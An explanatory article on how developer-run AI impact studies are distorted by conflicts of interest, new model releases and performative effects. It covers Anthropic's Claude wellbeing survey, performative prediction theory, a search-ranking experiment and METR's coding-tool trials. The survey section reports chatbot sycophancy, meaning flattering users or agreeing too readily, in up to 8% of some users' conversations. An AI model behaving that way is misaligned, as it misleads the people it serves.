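# Measuring the social effects of AI when the developer's own releases change what is measured

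## What goes wrong when a developer measures the effects of its own product?

An impact study measures how a product affects people, markets or institutions, not what the product can do. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now run impact studies of their own products. OpenAI has looked for signs of loneliness and emotional dependence among users of its chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic has asked users of its chatbot Claude how their lives are going. More than a billion people use AI, and developers hold usage records that nobody else has, so their studies are often the most detailed evidence available. But the studies are hard to interpret, because the developer has a stake in the results and keeps releasing new versions that change the people and habits being studied.

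### One study, two new models

Both difficulties appear in Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), which the company's Societal Impacts team published on 2 December. The team surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, measuring their life satisfaction, capability (how able they feel), self-knowledge and relationships. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report, three of the four averages showed no statistically significant change over the half-year. Capability, the fourth, fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among people aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times the overall drop.

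Claude users were doing about as well in September as in March, apart from feeling slightly less capable, but the model they were using had changed. Claude Sonnet 5 became the default on the Free and Pro plans on 30 June (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026), and Claude Opus 5 became the default on the Max plan on 24 July (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Opus 5 was the company's fourth model in two months, by Constantin's count (*Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, 2026). A participant on any of these plans who never changed their settings would have finished the study on a different model from the one they started with.

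The chatbot had also become less sycophantic, meaning less likely to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies. By September those shares had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, and Anthropic thinks its work against sycophancy may be part of the reason.

A flat average could therefore mean several things. Claude may have little effect on wellbeing. The spring version may have done some harm that the summer versions undid. Or the newer models may have done harm while an unrelated improvement in people's lives hid it. Two surveys of users can't separate these possibilities, and Anthropic doesn't claim they can. It had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, and it didn't test anyone's skills directly. It also notes that many young people start school or a new job in September, which might by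 itself make them feel less capable.

### Conflict of interest and reflexivity

Anthropic chose the questions for this study, controlled the data, and decided what to publish. A conflict of interest can affect a study at each of these points.

*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote its own survey questions instead of using validated clinical scales. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures", which are questionnaires whose reliability researchers have already checked. A developer's own scale isn't necessarily bad, but it makes the results harder to compare with other studies and gives readers less reason to trust that the wording doesn't favour the product.

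Anthropic also matched the answers to its usage records, which an outside researcher could not have done without its help. In a later pilot, described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, three outside groups chose their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, but they worked through Anthropic's analysis tool and under a contract that gave the company a right of review. Nobody outside the company can see which analyses it ran but left out of the wellbeing report.

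These problems don't show that the results are wrong. A company intent on good news probably would not have published a fall in capability that was worst among its youngest users. Christopher Ferguson, who teaches psychology at Stetson University, also pointed to the company's stake in the outcome, but he thought the findings fitted what he had seen himself. Still, outsiders have no way to check the results. This is an argument for evaluator independence, meaning the evaluator's freedom to choose questions, obtain data, analyse them and publish without the developer's consent.

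Reflexivity is a separate problem. It occurs when studying, predicting or acting on a social system changes that system. A developer that releases a new model to millions of people intervenes in their lives while trying to observe them. Anthropic would have found its flat averages just as hard to explain if it had no stake in the results.

### What a study has to compare

Suppose a study measures one participant's capability score in September. Y(1) is her score if she uses Claude, and Y(0) is her score in the same month if she doesn't. The effect of Claude on her score is Y(1) − Y(0), but researchers can observe only one of the two. If she uses Claude, the missing score is Y(0), which is called the counterfactual. Every impact study is in some way an attempt to estimate it.

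Her score in March is a poor estimate of Y(0), partly because she was already using Claude then and partly because other things happen to people in six months. Nobody can observe Y(0), but the average score of a control group, made up of people without the product, is a better estimate if the two groups are alike in everything except the product. Researchers can make the groups alike, on average, by assigning people to them at random.

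If people choose their own groups, the results are subject to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who enter or stay in a study differ from those who do not. Dropping out can distort the results as much as signing up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants (37%) answered again about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether. If the unhappiest users were the least likely to answer the second survey, the people who remained would look healthier than the original group even if nobody's mood had changed. To address this, the researchers used a Heckman correction, a statistical adjustment that models who comes back, and repeated the analysis on the 331 people who still used chatbots, with consistent results. Anthropic's study had a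 lower return rate of 28%.

Random assignment doesn't remove the bias caused by interference, which occurs when one person's use of the product changes other people's outcomes, including those of the control group. Writing Y(0), a person's score without Claude, as a single number assumes that the score depends only on that person's own use. For example, suppose Claude makes its users in an office work faster but feel less capable. If their manager starts to expect the same speed from everyone, a colleague without Claude may struggle to keep up and feel less capable too. Comparing a user with this colleague would show little difference, although Claude had lowered both scores.

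For this reason, the gap between users and non-users can be a poor guide to the total effect of deployment, which is the difference between a world where everyone has access and one where nobody does. In the notation, this is the average of Y(1) when everyone has the product minus the average of Y(0) when no one does. Governments and the public mostly want to know this quantity, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe both worlds.

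The notation also assumes that Y(1) is the outcome under one definite product. Anthropic's summer releases broke that assumption, because "uses Claude" referred to a different product in September than in March.

### How a release disturbs the measurement

A study of a product's effects is meant to measure how the product changes people. Problems arise when a system's output helps produce the outcome that people then use to judge the system. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank whose scoring model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the payments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. The bank's records now show a correct prediction, but not whether the applicant would have defaulted at the ordinary rate. A useful prediction can also be recorded as a mistake, as when a hospital's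 model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted and the staff arrange extra care that keeps the patient well.

Deployment can also make it hard to find a control group. As a product spreads, the people without it become few and unusual, and volunteers may refuse to give it up. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in its trials of AI coding tools. Researchers can instead draw both groups from existing users. In *AI Deactivation*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell in the fourteen-day group relative to the one-day group, and the difference persisted two weeks after people had gone back to AI. This is good evidence about the effects of stopping, but weaker evidence about what people's lives would have been like had AI assistants never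 arrived, because participants keep their old habits and most of the people around them carry on as before.

A release may also affect the measuring instrument. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used 25 automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in conversations. Each classifier is a language model given a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. In one version of the method, a conversation counts as positive if any message triggers the classifier. The researchers point out that this produces more false positives in long conversations, and they adjust for it in an appendix.

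Suppose the classifier wrongly reacts to one message in a hundred, at random, and flags any conversation that contains such a message. It will then flag about a tenth of all ten-message conversations and about a third of all forty-message ones. A new model that got people to chat for longer would raise the measured rate of emotional use, even if nobody's feelings had changed. This is instrument drift, a change in the measuring tool that looks like a change in the world. Developers that use their own models as measuring tools are especially exposed to it. Anthropic had Claude score the attitudes to AI that people expressed in interviews. Comparing such scores over time would mean little unless the scoring model stayed the same while the product changed.

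Finally, publishing the results can affect later surveys. Anthropic's main finding was that wellbeing was more strongly associated with deliberate use of AI than with the amount of use. The correlation between deliberate use and self-knowledge was 0.36, while time spent on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. Some Claude users who hear about this may become more deliberate, while others may just learn which answer sounds healthy and give it in the next survey. The effect of one research post is probably small, but it could be much larger if the company built the finding into the product, for example with a reminder to stop and think before opening a new chat.

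### Why an independent evaluator is not enough

Zhao and colleagues work at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon, not at OpenAI, which removes one reason to doubt their result. But they still could not find a control group unaffected by AI.

A developer can also take part in a well-controlled study while having a stake in the result. Alongside its analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI took part in a 28-day randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes the trial in full. The 981 participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, each combining one of three chatbot modalities, such as text or voice, with one of three kinds of task. Because the groups ran under set conditions, comparing them is far less open to distortion by outside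 changes, such as a new release, than comparing March with September. It still mattered who chose the question, however. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial could compare ways of using the chatbot but could not compare using it with not using it.

| | Deployment disturbs the comparison | The product stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer takes part in the evaluation** | Anthropic's wellbeing survey, with two new default models between the waves | The 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, with GPT-4o in nine set conditions |
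| **The evaluator is independent** | The experiment by Zhao and colleagues, with a control group of habitual ChatGPT users | A hypothetical trial: a university gives a downloadable model to a random half of its first-year students and keeps the same copy all year |

Even the hypothetical trial in the last cell has weaknesses. Students talk to each other and share their work, so the two halves of the year group would influence each other. By the time the university had its answer, most people outside it would have moved on to newer models.

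### Where the idea of reflexivity comes from

Social scientists worried about reflexivity long before chatbots existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority prompts activity that changes the outcome. Morgenstern considered this a basic difference between forecasting social and natural events, and concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible.

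The sociologist Robert Merton, in "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948), concentrated on false beliefs that make themselves true. In his best-known example, depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is about to fail, rush to withdraw their money, and so bring the bank down. Merton added that the believers will then point to the collapse as proof that they were right all along. (Morgenstern's pessimism met a mathematical reply in 1954, when Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can in principle allow for the reaction it causes.)

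The philosopher Roger Buck turned the idea into a test in "Reflexive Predictions" (1963). Roughly, a prediction is reflexive if its truth depends on whether people hear it. The test separates forecasts that alter events from those that are simply right or wrong.

In a 1976 critique of policy evaluation, the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical patterns in past data partly reflect how people responded to the policies of the time. If a government changes the policy, people revise their expectations and plans, and the old patterns may no longer hold. The same objection applies to a developer that uses data on last year's model to predict the effects of next year's.

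In 1995, the philosopher Ian Hacking wrote that people who learn that experts have placed them in a category may come to think and behave differently, until the experts have to revise the category to fit them. He called these "looping effects", and multiple personality was one of his main examples. "Problematic use" of chatbots, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab already measure, could become another example if users start to recognise themselves in the description.

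## Can a prediction stay accurate when using it changes the outcome?

It can, under fairly mild conditions, but the accurate prediction may not be the best one to publish. The mathematics comes from economic and election forecasting and, since 2020, from machine learning. It also explains why a developer can keep collecting data on its own product without learning what effects a different product would have had.

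### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, studying prices, and Simon, studying elections, asked under what conditions a published prediction can still be right after people react to it. Publishing an election forecast can change the result, because voters may switch to the predicted winner or to the underdog. A forecast kept private until the event is over avoids this problem.

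Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof that a forecast of a single number can come true even if publishing it changes the outcome. Let p be the published forecast and y the outcome, both between 0 and 1, like a candidate's share of the vote. The response function R gives the outcome that follows each forecast, so y = R(p), and the forecast comes true if p = R(p). The proof assumes that R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. At p = 0, the difference R(p) − p equals R(0), which can't be below zero. At p = 1, it equals R(1) − 1, which can't be above zero. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous quantity that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some p, and that forecast matches the outcome it causes.

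Suppose a company that runs an online course announces θ, the share of students it expects to drop out. A higher figure discourages students more, so each drops out with probability 0.2 + 0.5θ. The forecast comes true when θ = 0.2 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 0.4, or a 40% dropout rate.

The argument fails without continuity. If all the students stayed whenever the forecast was 50% or more, and all left whenever it was lower, no forecast would come true. Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that a correct forecast exists, and the company still has to find it.

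### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out what happens when deploying a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. They called this performative prediction.

In their notation, θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The course company's model is a single number, so θ is its forecast. A data point z = (x, y) combines a person's features x with an outcome y. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ predicted z. For the course company, y is 1 for a student who drops out and 0 for one who stays, and the loss is the squared error (y − θ)².

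Standard machine learning assumes that all data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead use a distribution map D, which assigns to each model θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear once θ is in use. In the example, D(θ) is a population in which a fraction 0.2 + 0.5θ drops out. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about:

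PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model can now be the best in two ways. A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that θₛ produces, so θₛ minimises Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) over all θ. A model θₒ is performatively optimal if it minimises PR(θ), the loss of model θ on the data that θ produces.

Retraining leads towards stable models. The developer releases a model, collects the data that follow, fits the best model to those data, releases that one, and so on. With squared error, the best single forecast is simply the dropout rate in the latest data. If the company starts by announcing 0, this happens:

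| Forecast announced | Dropout rate that follows | Average loss after the announcement | Best forecast for the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.220 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.230 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.235 | 0.375 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.40 |

Whether retraining settles down depends on three numbers. The first, ε, measures how strongly the data react to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

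W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters and W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by shifting probability around. Raising the dropout forecast by 0.1 moves 5% of students from staying to leaving, so ε is 0.5.

The other two numbers, γ and β, describe the loss. The loss is γ-strongly convex if, as θ varies, it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ. It is β-smooth in the data if its slope in θ changes by at most β times the change in z. The slope of (y − θ)² in θ is 2(θ − y), so γ and β are both 2 in the example.

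Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. In the example, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the distance to the stable value of 0.4 halves each round, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1.

If people react too strongly, retraining may never reach a stable forecast. Suppose students defy the forecast and drop out with probability 1 − θ, so that ε is 1. A stable forecast of 0.5 still exists, as the 1954 theorem implies. But if the company first forecasts 0, every student drops out, so it changes the forecast to 1. Every student then stays, the company returns to 0, and the cycle repeats.

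A developer can also choose how much data to collect between releases. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, releasing every small update works well if people react weakly. If they react strongly, it is faster to release less often and gather more data in between.

### Why more data from a stable model don't help

The company's loss rose in every round shown in the table. After it announced a forecast of 0, 20% of students dropped out, and it calculated that a forecast of 0.2 would have had a loss of only 0.16 on those data. But when it announced 0.2, more students dropped out and the loss was 0.22.

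If q is the dropout rate and θ is the forecast, the average squared error, PR(θ), is q(1 − q) + (q − θ)². The first part measures how unpredictable each student is, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Since q = 0.2 + 0.5θ, PR(θ) = 0.2 + 0.1θ. The company gets the lowest possible loss, 0.20, by announcing that nobody will drop out, although 20% then do. At the stable forecast of 0.4, the two parts are 0.24 and 0. At a forecast of 0, they are 0.16 and 0.04. The company deliberately accepts a small forecast error because the lower forecast makes students easier to predict.

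A company that has settled on a forecast of 0.4 can't discover this from its own records, which all come from a population in which 40% drop out. On those data, a forecast of 0 has a loss of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the current forecast. More data of the same kind would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. Current data are enough to check that a model is stable, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how people would behave under models that nobody has released.

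The biased coin in Perdomo and colleagues' paper has the same feature. The chance of heads depends partly on a visible sign and partly on the forecast. If the sign shifts the chance by 0.2 and the feedback strength is also 0.2, the stable model correctly forecasts a 75% chance of heads when the sign favours heads. The optimal model forecasts 83% in the same case, but the true chance is then 77%. Its loss is still slightly lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable.

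Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk to separate the two ways of doing well. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a possible replacement:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term measures learning, or how well the new model fits people as they are now. The bracket measures steering, which means lowering prediction error by changing people's behaviour. For a company that moves from 0.4 to 0, the learning term is 0.40, and on that term alone the move would look like a mistake. The steering term is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, which brings the total to 0.20.

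A low prediction error is not evidence that people are better off. Steering helps the students in this example, since half as many drop out. But if θ were the forecast share of students who finish the course, with the same formula, the company would again minimise its loss by announcing 0, and half as many students would finish.

Researchers disagree about how to handle such effects. Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. The first, "appraisal", is that modellers should judge the effects of a prediction and welcome the good ones. The second, "mitigation", is that they should model people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape models in ways that damage their credibility and mitigation may give up real benefits.

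### A perfect record can be the worst possible result

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to the 1954 question and answered it more fully, with a new proof that doesn't need continuity and an efficient way to find the forecasts. The proof covers predictions that affect people's outcomes but not their features.

The standard in this work is multicalibration. A forecast is calibrated if it matches what happens on average, and multicalibrated if this also holds within many groups of people and at different levels of the forecast. Randomising gets around the continuity problem. The stubborn students all leave if the forecast is below 50% and all stay otherwise. If the company announces 49% to a randomly chosen half of its classes and 51% to the other half, half of all students leave and the average forecast is 50%. But everyone in the 49%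 classes leaves, so the randomised forecast passes only those checks that treat nearly equal forecasts alike.

Perdomo's general method starts with an algorithm that stays calibrated even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The algorithm runs for n rounds and uses a forecasting rule in each. For each new person, the final forecaster picks one of those n rules at random. With good algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as in ordinary statistics.

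Perdomo also proved that multicalibrated forecasts, though stable, can have the highest performative risk of all. When a forecast is fully self-fulfilling, announcing θ makes the event happen with probability θ, so every forecast is perfectly calibrated. But announcing 0 or 1 gives a loss of zero, while announcing 0.5 turns the outcome into a coin toss and gives a loss of 0.25, the highest possible. So even if a developer predicts its users' behaviour accurately, outsiders learn very little about whether the product has made that behaviour better, worse or merely more predictable.

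### Finding out how people respond

To move away from a stable point, the company has to see what happens under other forecasts. Suppose it tells a random half of its students that 30% will drop out and the other half that 50% will, and the two groups don't share their forecasts. If 35% of the first group and 45% of the second then drop out, a straight line through these two points recovers the formula 0.2 + 0.5θ, and the company can calculate that announcing 0 would have the lowest loss. Because 0 is well outside the range of forecasts it tested, this result is reliable only if the relationship is still linear there.

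Most real systems make a separate prediction for each person, which can also make it hard to separate the effect of a prediction from the effects of the data behind it. A school might calculate each pupil's risk of failing from attendance alone, so that pupils with poor attendance always get a high risk score. If they later fail, a researcher can't tell how much is due to missed lessons and how much to the way teachers treat pupils with high scores. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that in general nobody can separate these two effects if the score is a fixed function of the features used to calculate it.

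They also found conditions under which the effect of predictions on outcomes can be measured, provided someone recorded the predictions. The simplest is some randomness in the score. Another is a score with discrete categories, because pupils with nearly the same attendance can then fall on different sides of a cut-off. The effect can also show up if the scoring model is more complicated than the true link between features and outcomes, since the model's irregularities will appear in the outcomes only if the scores affect them. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is a record of which model version answered each user, preferably with some random assignment.

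Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang also calculated how much error is added after a release by ignoring people's reactions. In a simple linear case, this error grows with the square of the reaction strength and with the average squared difference between the old and new models' predictions. Old data are therefore still useful after a minor update but may predict poorly after a major one.

### Performative power and the search experiment

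A company can gain from steering only if people react to what it does. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined a firm's performative power as the largest average change in its users that it could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z(u, f))]

U is the set of users, |U| is their number, and the sum runs over every user u. z(u) is the user's data under the current algorithm, and z(u, f) is what it would be if the firm took action f. F is the set of actions the firm could take. "dist" is the chosen measure of the difference between z(u) and z(u, f), E is the average over chance, and "sup" is the largest value over all the actions. If the course company currently announces 0.4, and z is a student's probability of dropping out, then announcing 0 would lower that probability by 0.2 and announcing 1 would raise it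 by 0.3, so the company's performative power is 0.3.

The formula averages the size of each person's change, so opposite changes don't cancel. If a new chatbot made half its users one point lonelier and the other half one point less lonely, average loneliness would stay flat, but P would be at least 1. For the same reason, Anthropic's flat wellbeing averages don't show that Claude has little influence on its users.

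In theory, a firm with no performative power can only learn from people as they are, much as a small seller has to accept the market price. In the market model that Hardt and colleagues studied, a monopoly has the most performative power, personalised predictions increase that power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measures a form of this power in online search, namely how much traffic Google can redirect by rearranging a results page. The question came from an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own comparison-shopping service in search results.

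The researchers built a Chrome browser extension, Powermeter, which let them run experiments without Google's cooperation. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, then showed it in a randomly chosen arrangement. On Google, it left the page unchanged, swapped two of the first three ordinary results, hid advertisements or shopping boxes, or combined hiding with a swap. It never added or rewrote anything. Repeating a search brought up the same arrangement, and the researchers discarded each person's first four days of data in case people behaved differently at the start. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 participants, almost all on Google.

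Moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a 44% drop. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. The largest drop, 66%, occurred when the result moved down one place and the page also showed advertisements and a shopping box, compared with the original order with those elements hidden. This figure applies only to searches for which Google shows a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data, or fewer than 2,000 clicks across all the arrangements. The researchers recruited the participants personally, and they were not a representative sample. But the Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place move in the United Kingdom, so the basic finding probably isn't peculiar to this group.

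The experiment also produced something close to a stable point in practice. In every ordering tested, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. A search company that judged its ranking by clicks alone would therefore find support for whichever of these orderings it used. Google's order still wasn't arbitrary, because its usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there. The clicks reflected both learning and steering, and only randomly rearranging the results could separate the two.

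To show what such measurements might mean in an antitrust case, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt estimated how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could redirect:

0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 0.30

Only the 0.66 comes from their experiment. They assumed that 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and that the loss in second place is 20% smaller than in first. The 80% has some support, since the Commission's decision put Google's share of traffic to comparison-shopping sites in Europe at up to 82%. The 70% is purely illustrative. Replacing the 0.66 with 0.44, the loss from a simple swap, lowers the result from 30% to about 20%. The 30% is best read as a demonstration of the method.

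### How far the theory carries to impact studies

The most serious gap for impact studies is that the basic framework always has some model in use. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that without a no-deployment case, the framework can't define the effect of deployment. The dropout formula has the same gap, because announcing a forecast of 0 is different from announcing nothing, and no value of θ gives the dropout rate among students who never hear a forecast. If retraining has reached a stable point, another round changes nothing, but having a model at all may still change a great deal. Defining the total effect of deployment requires an extra term for a world without the product.

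The basic map also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before. But if Anthropic brought back its spring model, its users would not be the same as they were in spring, because they would have spent months with other versions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension, proposed by Brown and colleagues in 2022, in which the new distribution depends on both the model and the previous distribution. Suppose the dropout rate moves half of the remaining distance to its new level each month. If the company switches from 0.4 to 0, the rate falls from 40% to 30%, then to 25%, and slowly towards 20%. A study after one month would find half of the full effect.

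The basic theory also leaves open how long people take to adjust. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that drivers may adapt to a new navigation system within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model works. A developer that releases four models in two months may never see the settled effect of any of them. In the theory, deployment also causes all changes. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish these internal changes from external ones, such as the ageing of a hospital's patient population. In Anthropic's September survey, the start of the school year would be an external change.

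Another simplification is to assume that existing users represent future ones. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what data on an app's existing users can show about future users when both groups react to the app's predictions. In their worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the sample makes the model look more accurate than it is. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. A survey of current Claude users could likewise make a prediction look more accurate than it is, even if every one of them answered.

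In the original setup, people react to a model's exact parameters, which hardly anyone could know. Later versions assume that people react only to the model's outputs, which also allows proofs of convergence under conditions that suit modern neural networks better. A general assistant still fits poorly, because Claude doesn't announce a forecast of each user's loneliness and its developer doesn't train it to minimise the error of one. Researchers can write D(θ) for the moods, jobs or opinions that follow the release of model θ, but the convergence theorem tells them little about these outcomes. Performative power is easier to apply to an assistant, because F can be any set of product changes and z any outcome that researchers know how to measure.

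Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say that their framework doesn't adequately capture Hacking's looping effects. In the framework, the dropout rate may rise or fall, but "dropping out" always means the same thing. If the outcome y is "problematic use" of a chatbot, its meaning may change as well as its rate.

The newest work comes closer to what impact studies need. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that most papers in the field have looked for stable models, and instead develops ways to draw statistically valid conclusions from data that change in response to the model. But the field has little real data for testing its methods. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has built a distribution map by releasing different models and recording what followed. Researchers mostly use simulations, or real datasets with an invented reaction added. A developer that has released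 a dozen models to millions of people has come closer than anyone to collecting such a map, although its records mix the effects of each release with those of everything else happening at the time.

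## How does the spread of AI distort studies of work and jobs?

As AI tools become common at work, the people who gain most from them become less willing to work without them, so randomised trials miss some of the largest gains. A new product can also change a developer's usage statistics while people's jobs stay the same, and employment studies have no control group unaffected by AI.

### METR's two trials of coding tools

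Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The programmers thought AI had sped them up, and on average they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

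METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. Returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

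In the second trial, programmers estimated how long each task would take before they knew whether they could use AI for it. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, infers that METR fitted roughly this equation:

log(time taken) = a + b × log(estimated time without AI) + c × AI + error

Here AI is 1 if METR allowed it and 0 if not. The programmer's own estimate accounts for much of the difference between big and small tasks, which makes the effect of AI easier to see. c measures that effect as a proportion. If c is −0.2, for example, tasks take about 18% less time with AI.

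Random assignment makes the two sets of tasks alike on average, but only among the tasks included in the study. METR concluded that too many programmers and tasks were missing from its study, and that its results no longer reliably showed how much AI was helping.

### Which way each problem pushes the result

Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. If they are also the people whom AI helps most, the trial underestimates the average speed-up. That "if" matters, because the programmers in the first trial were badly wrong about their own gains. But expectations did carry some information in the second trial. TFD found that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. (TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it made the difference larger, so this is only suggestive.)

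Between 30% and 50% of the programmers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The true average saving is 20%, but if she holds back those two, the trial measures 5%. If AI then improves until it saves 80% on half of her tasks, and she holds back all of those, the true average rises to 42.5% but the trial still measures 5%.

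METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. For the task that takes 20 hours instead of 2, the extra 18 hours would have earned $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. Lower pay gave programmers less reason to work without AI, so it probably made the same bias worse. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare. Only 10 of the original 16 programmers came back, so the change from 19% slower to 18% faster may not reflect progress in AI alone.

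Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had randomly assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the tasks that are going slowly, the average time for the remaining tasks without AI is too low, and the trial again underestimates the speed-up.

The direction of the distortion is less clear for programmers who use agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A programmer may start an agent and work on something else while it runs. AI looks slower than it is if she records the agent's whole running time, but faster than it is if she records only the minutes she spent giving instructions and forgets the time she lost switching between tasks. Differences in quality could also push the result either way, since some programmers said that using AI changed how much documentation they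 ended up with for the same task, or how good the code was.

Finally, some programmers had started choosing tasks that suit AI. The time saved on these tasks may be real but still overstate AI's benefit if the tasks were hardly worth doing before.

METR thinks the result is probably a lower bound, and that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. TFD made a rough correction by assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing, and that AI helped the missing half about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the trial. This raised the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speed-up, but they still can't account for tasks unlike any that programmers submitted, such as the one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

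### What METR could do instead

METR listed six other ways to study the question. Each would avoid some of these problems at a cost:

| Design | Advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Expensive, and more so as working without AI takes relatively longer |
| Records of everyday AI use | Plentiful and realistic | People choose when to use AI, so selection effects remain |
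| Questionnaires | Cheap and quick | People are poor judges of how long work would have taken without AI |
| Tasks set by the researchers | Nobody can hold back a task | The tasks are less like the programmers' own work |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Easy to standardise and repeat | High scores may not carry over to real projects |
| Random assignment of people instead of tasks | Less selection of tasks | More people refuse to take part, and the estimate is less precise |

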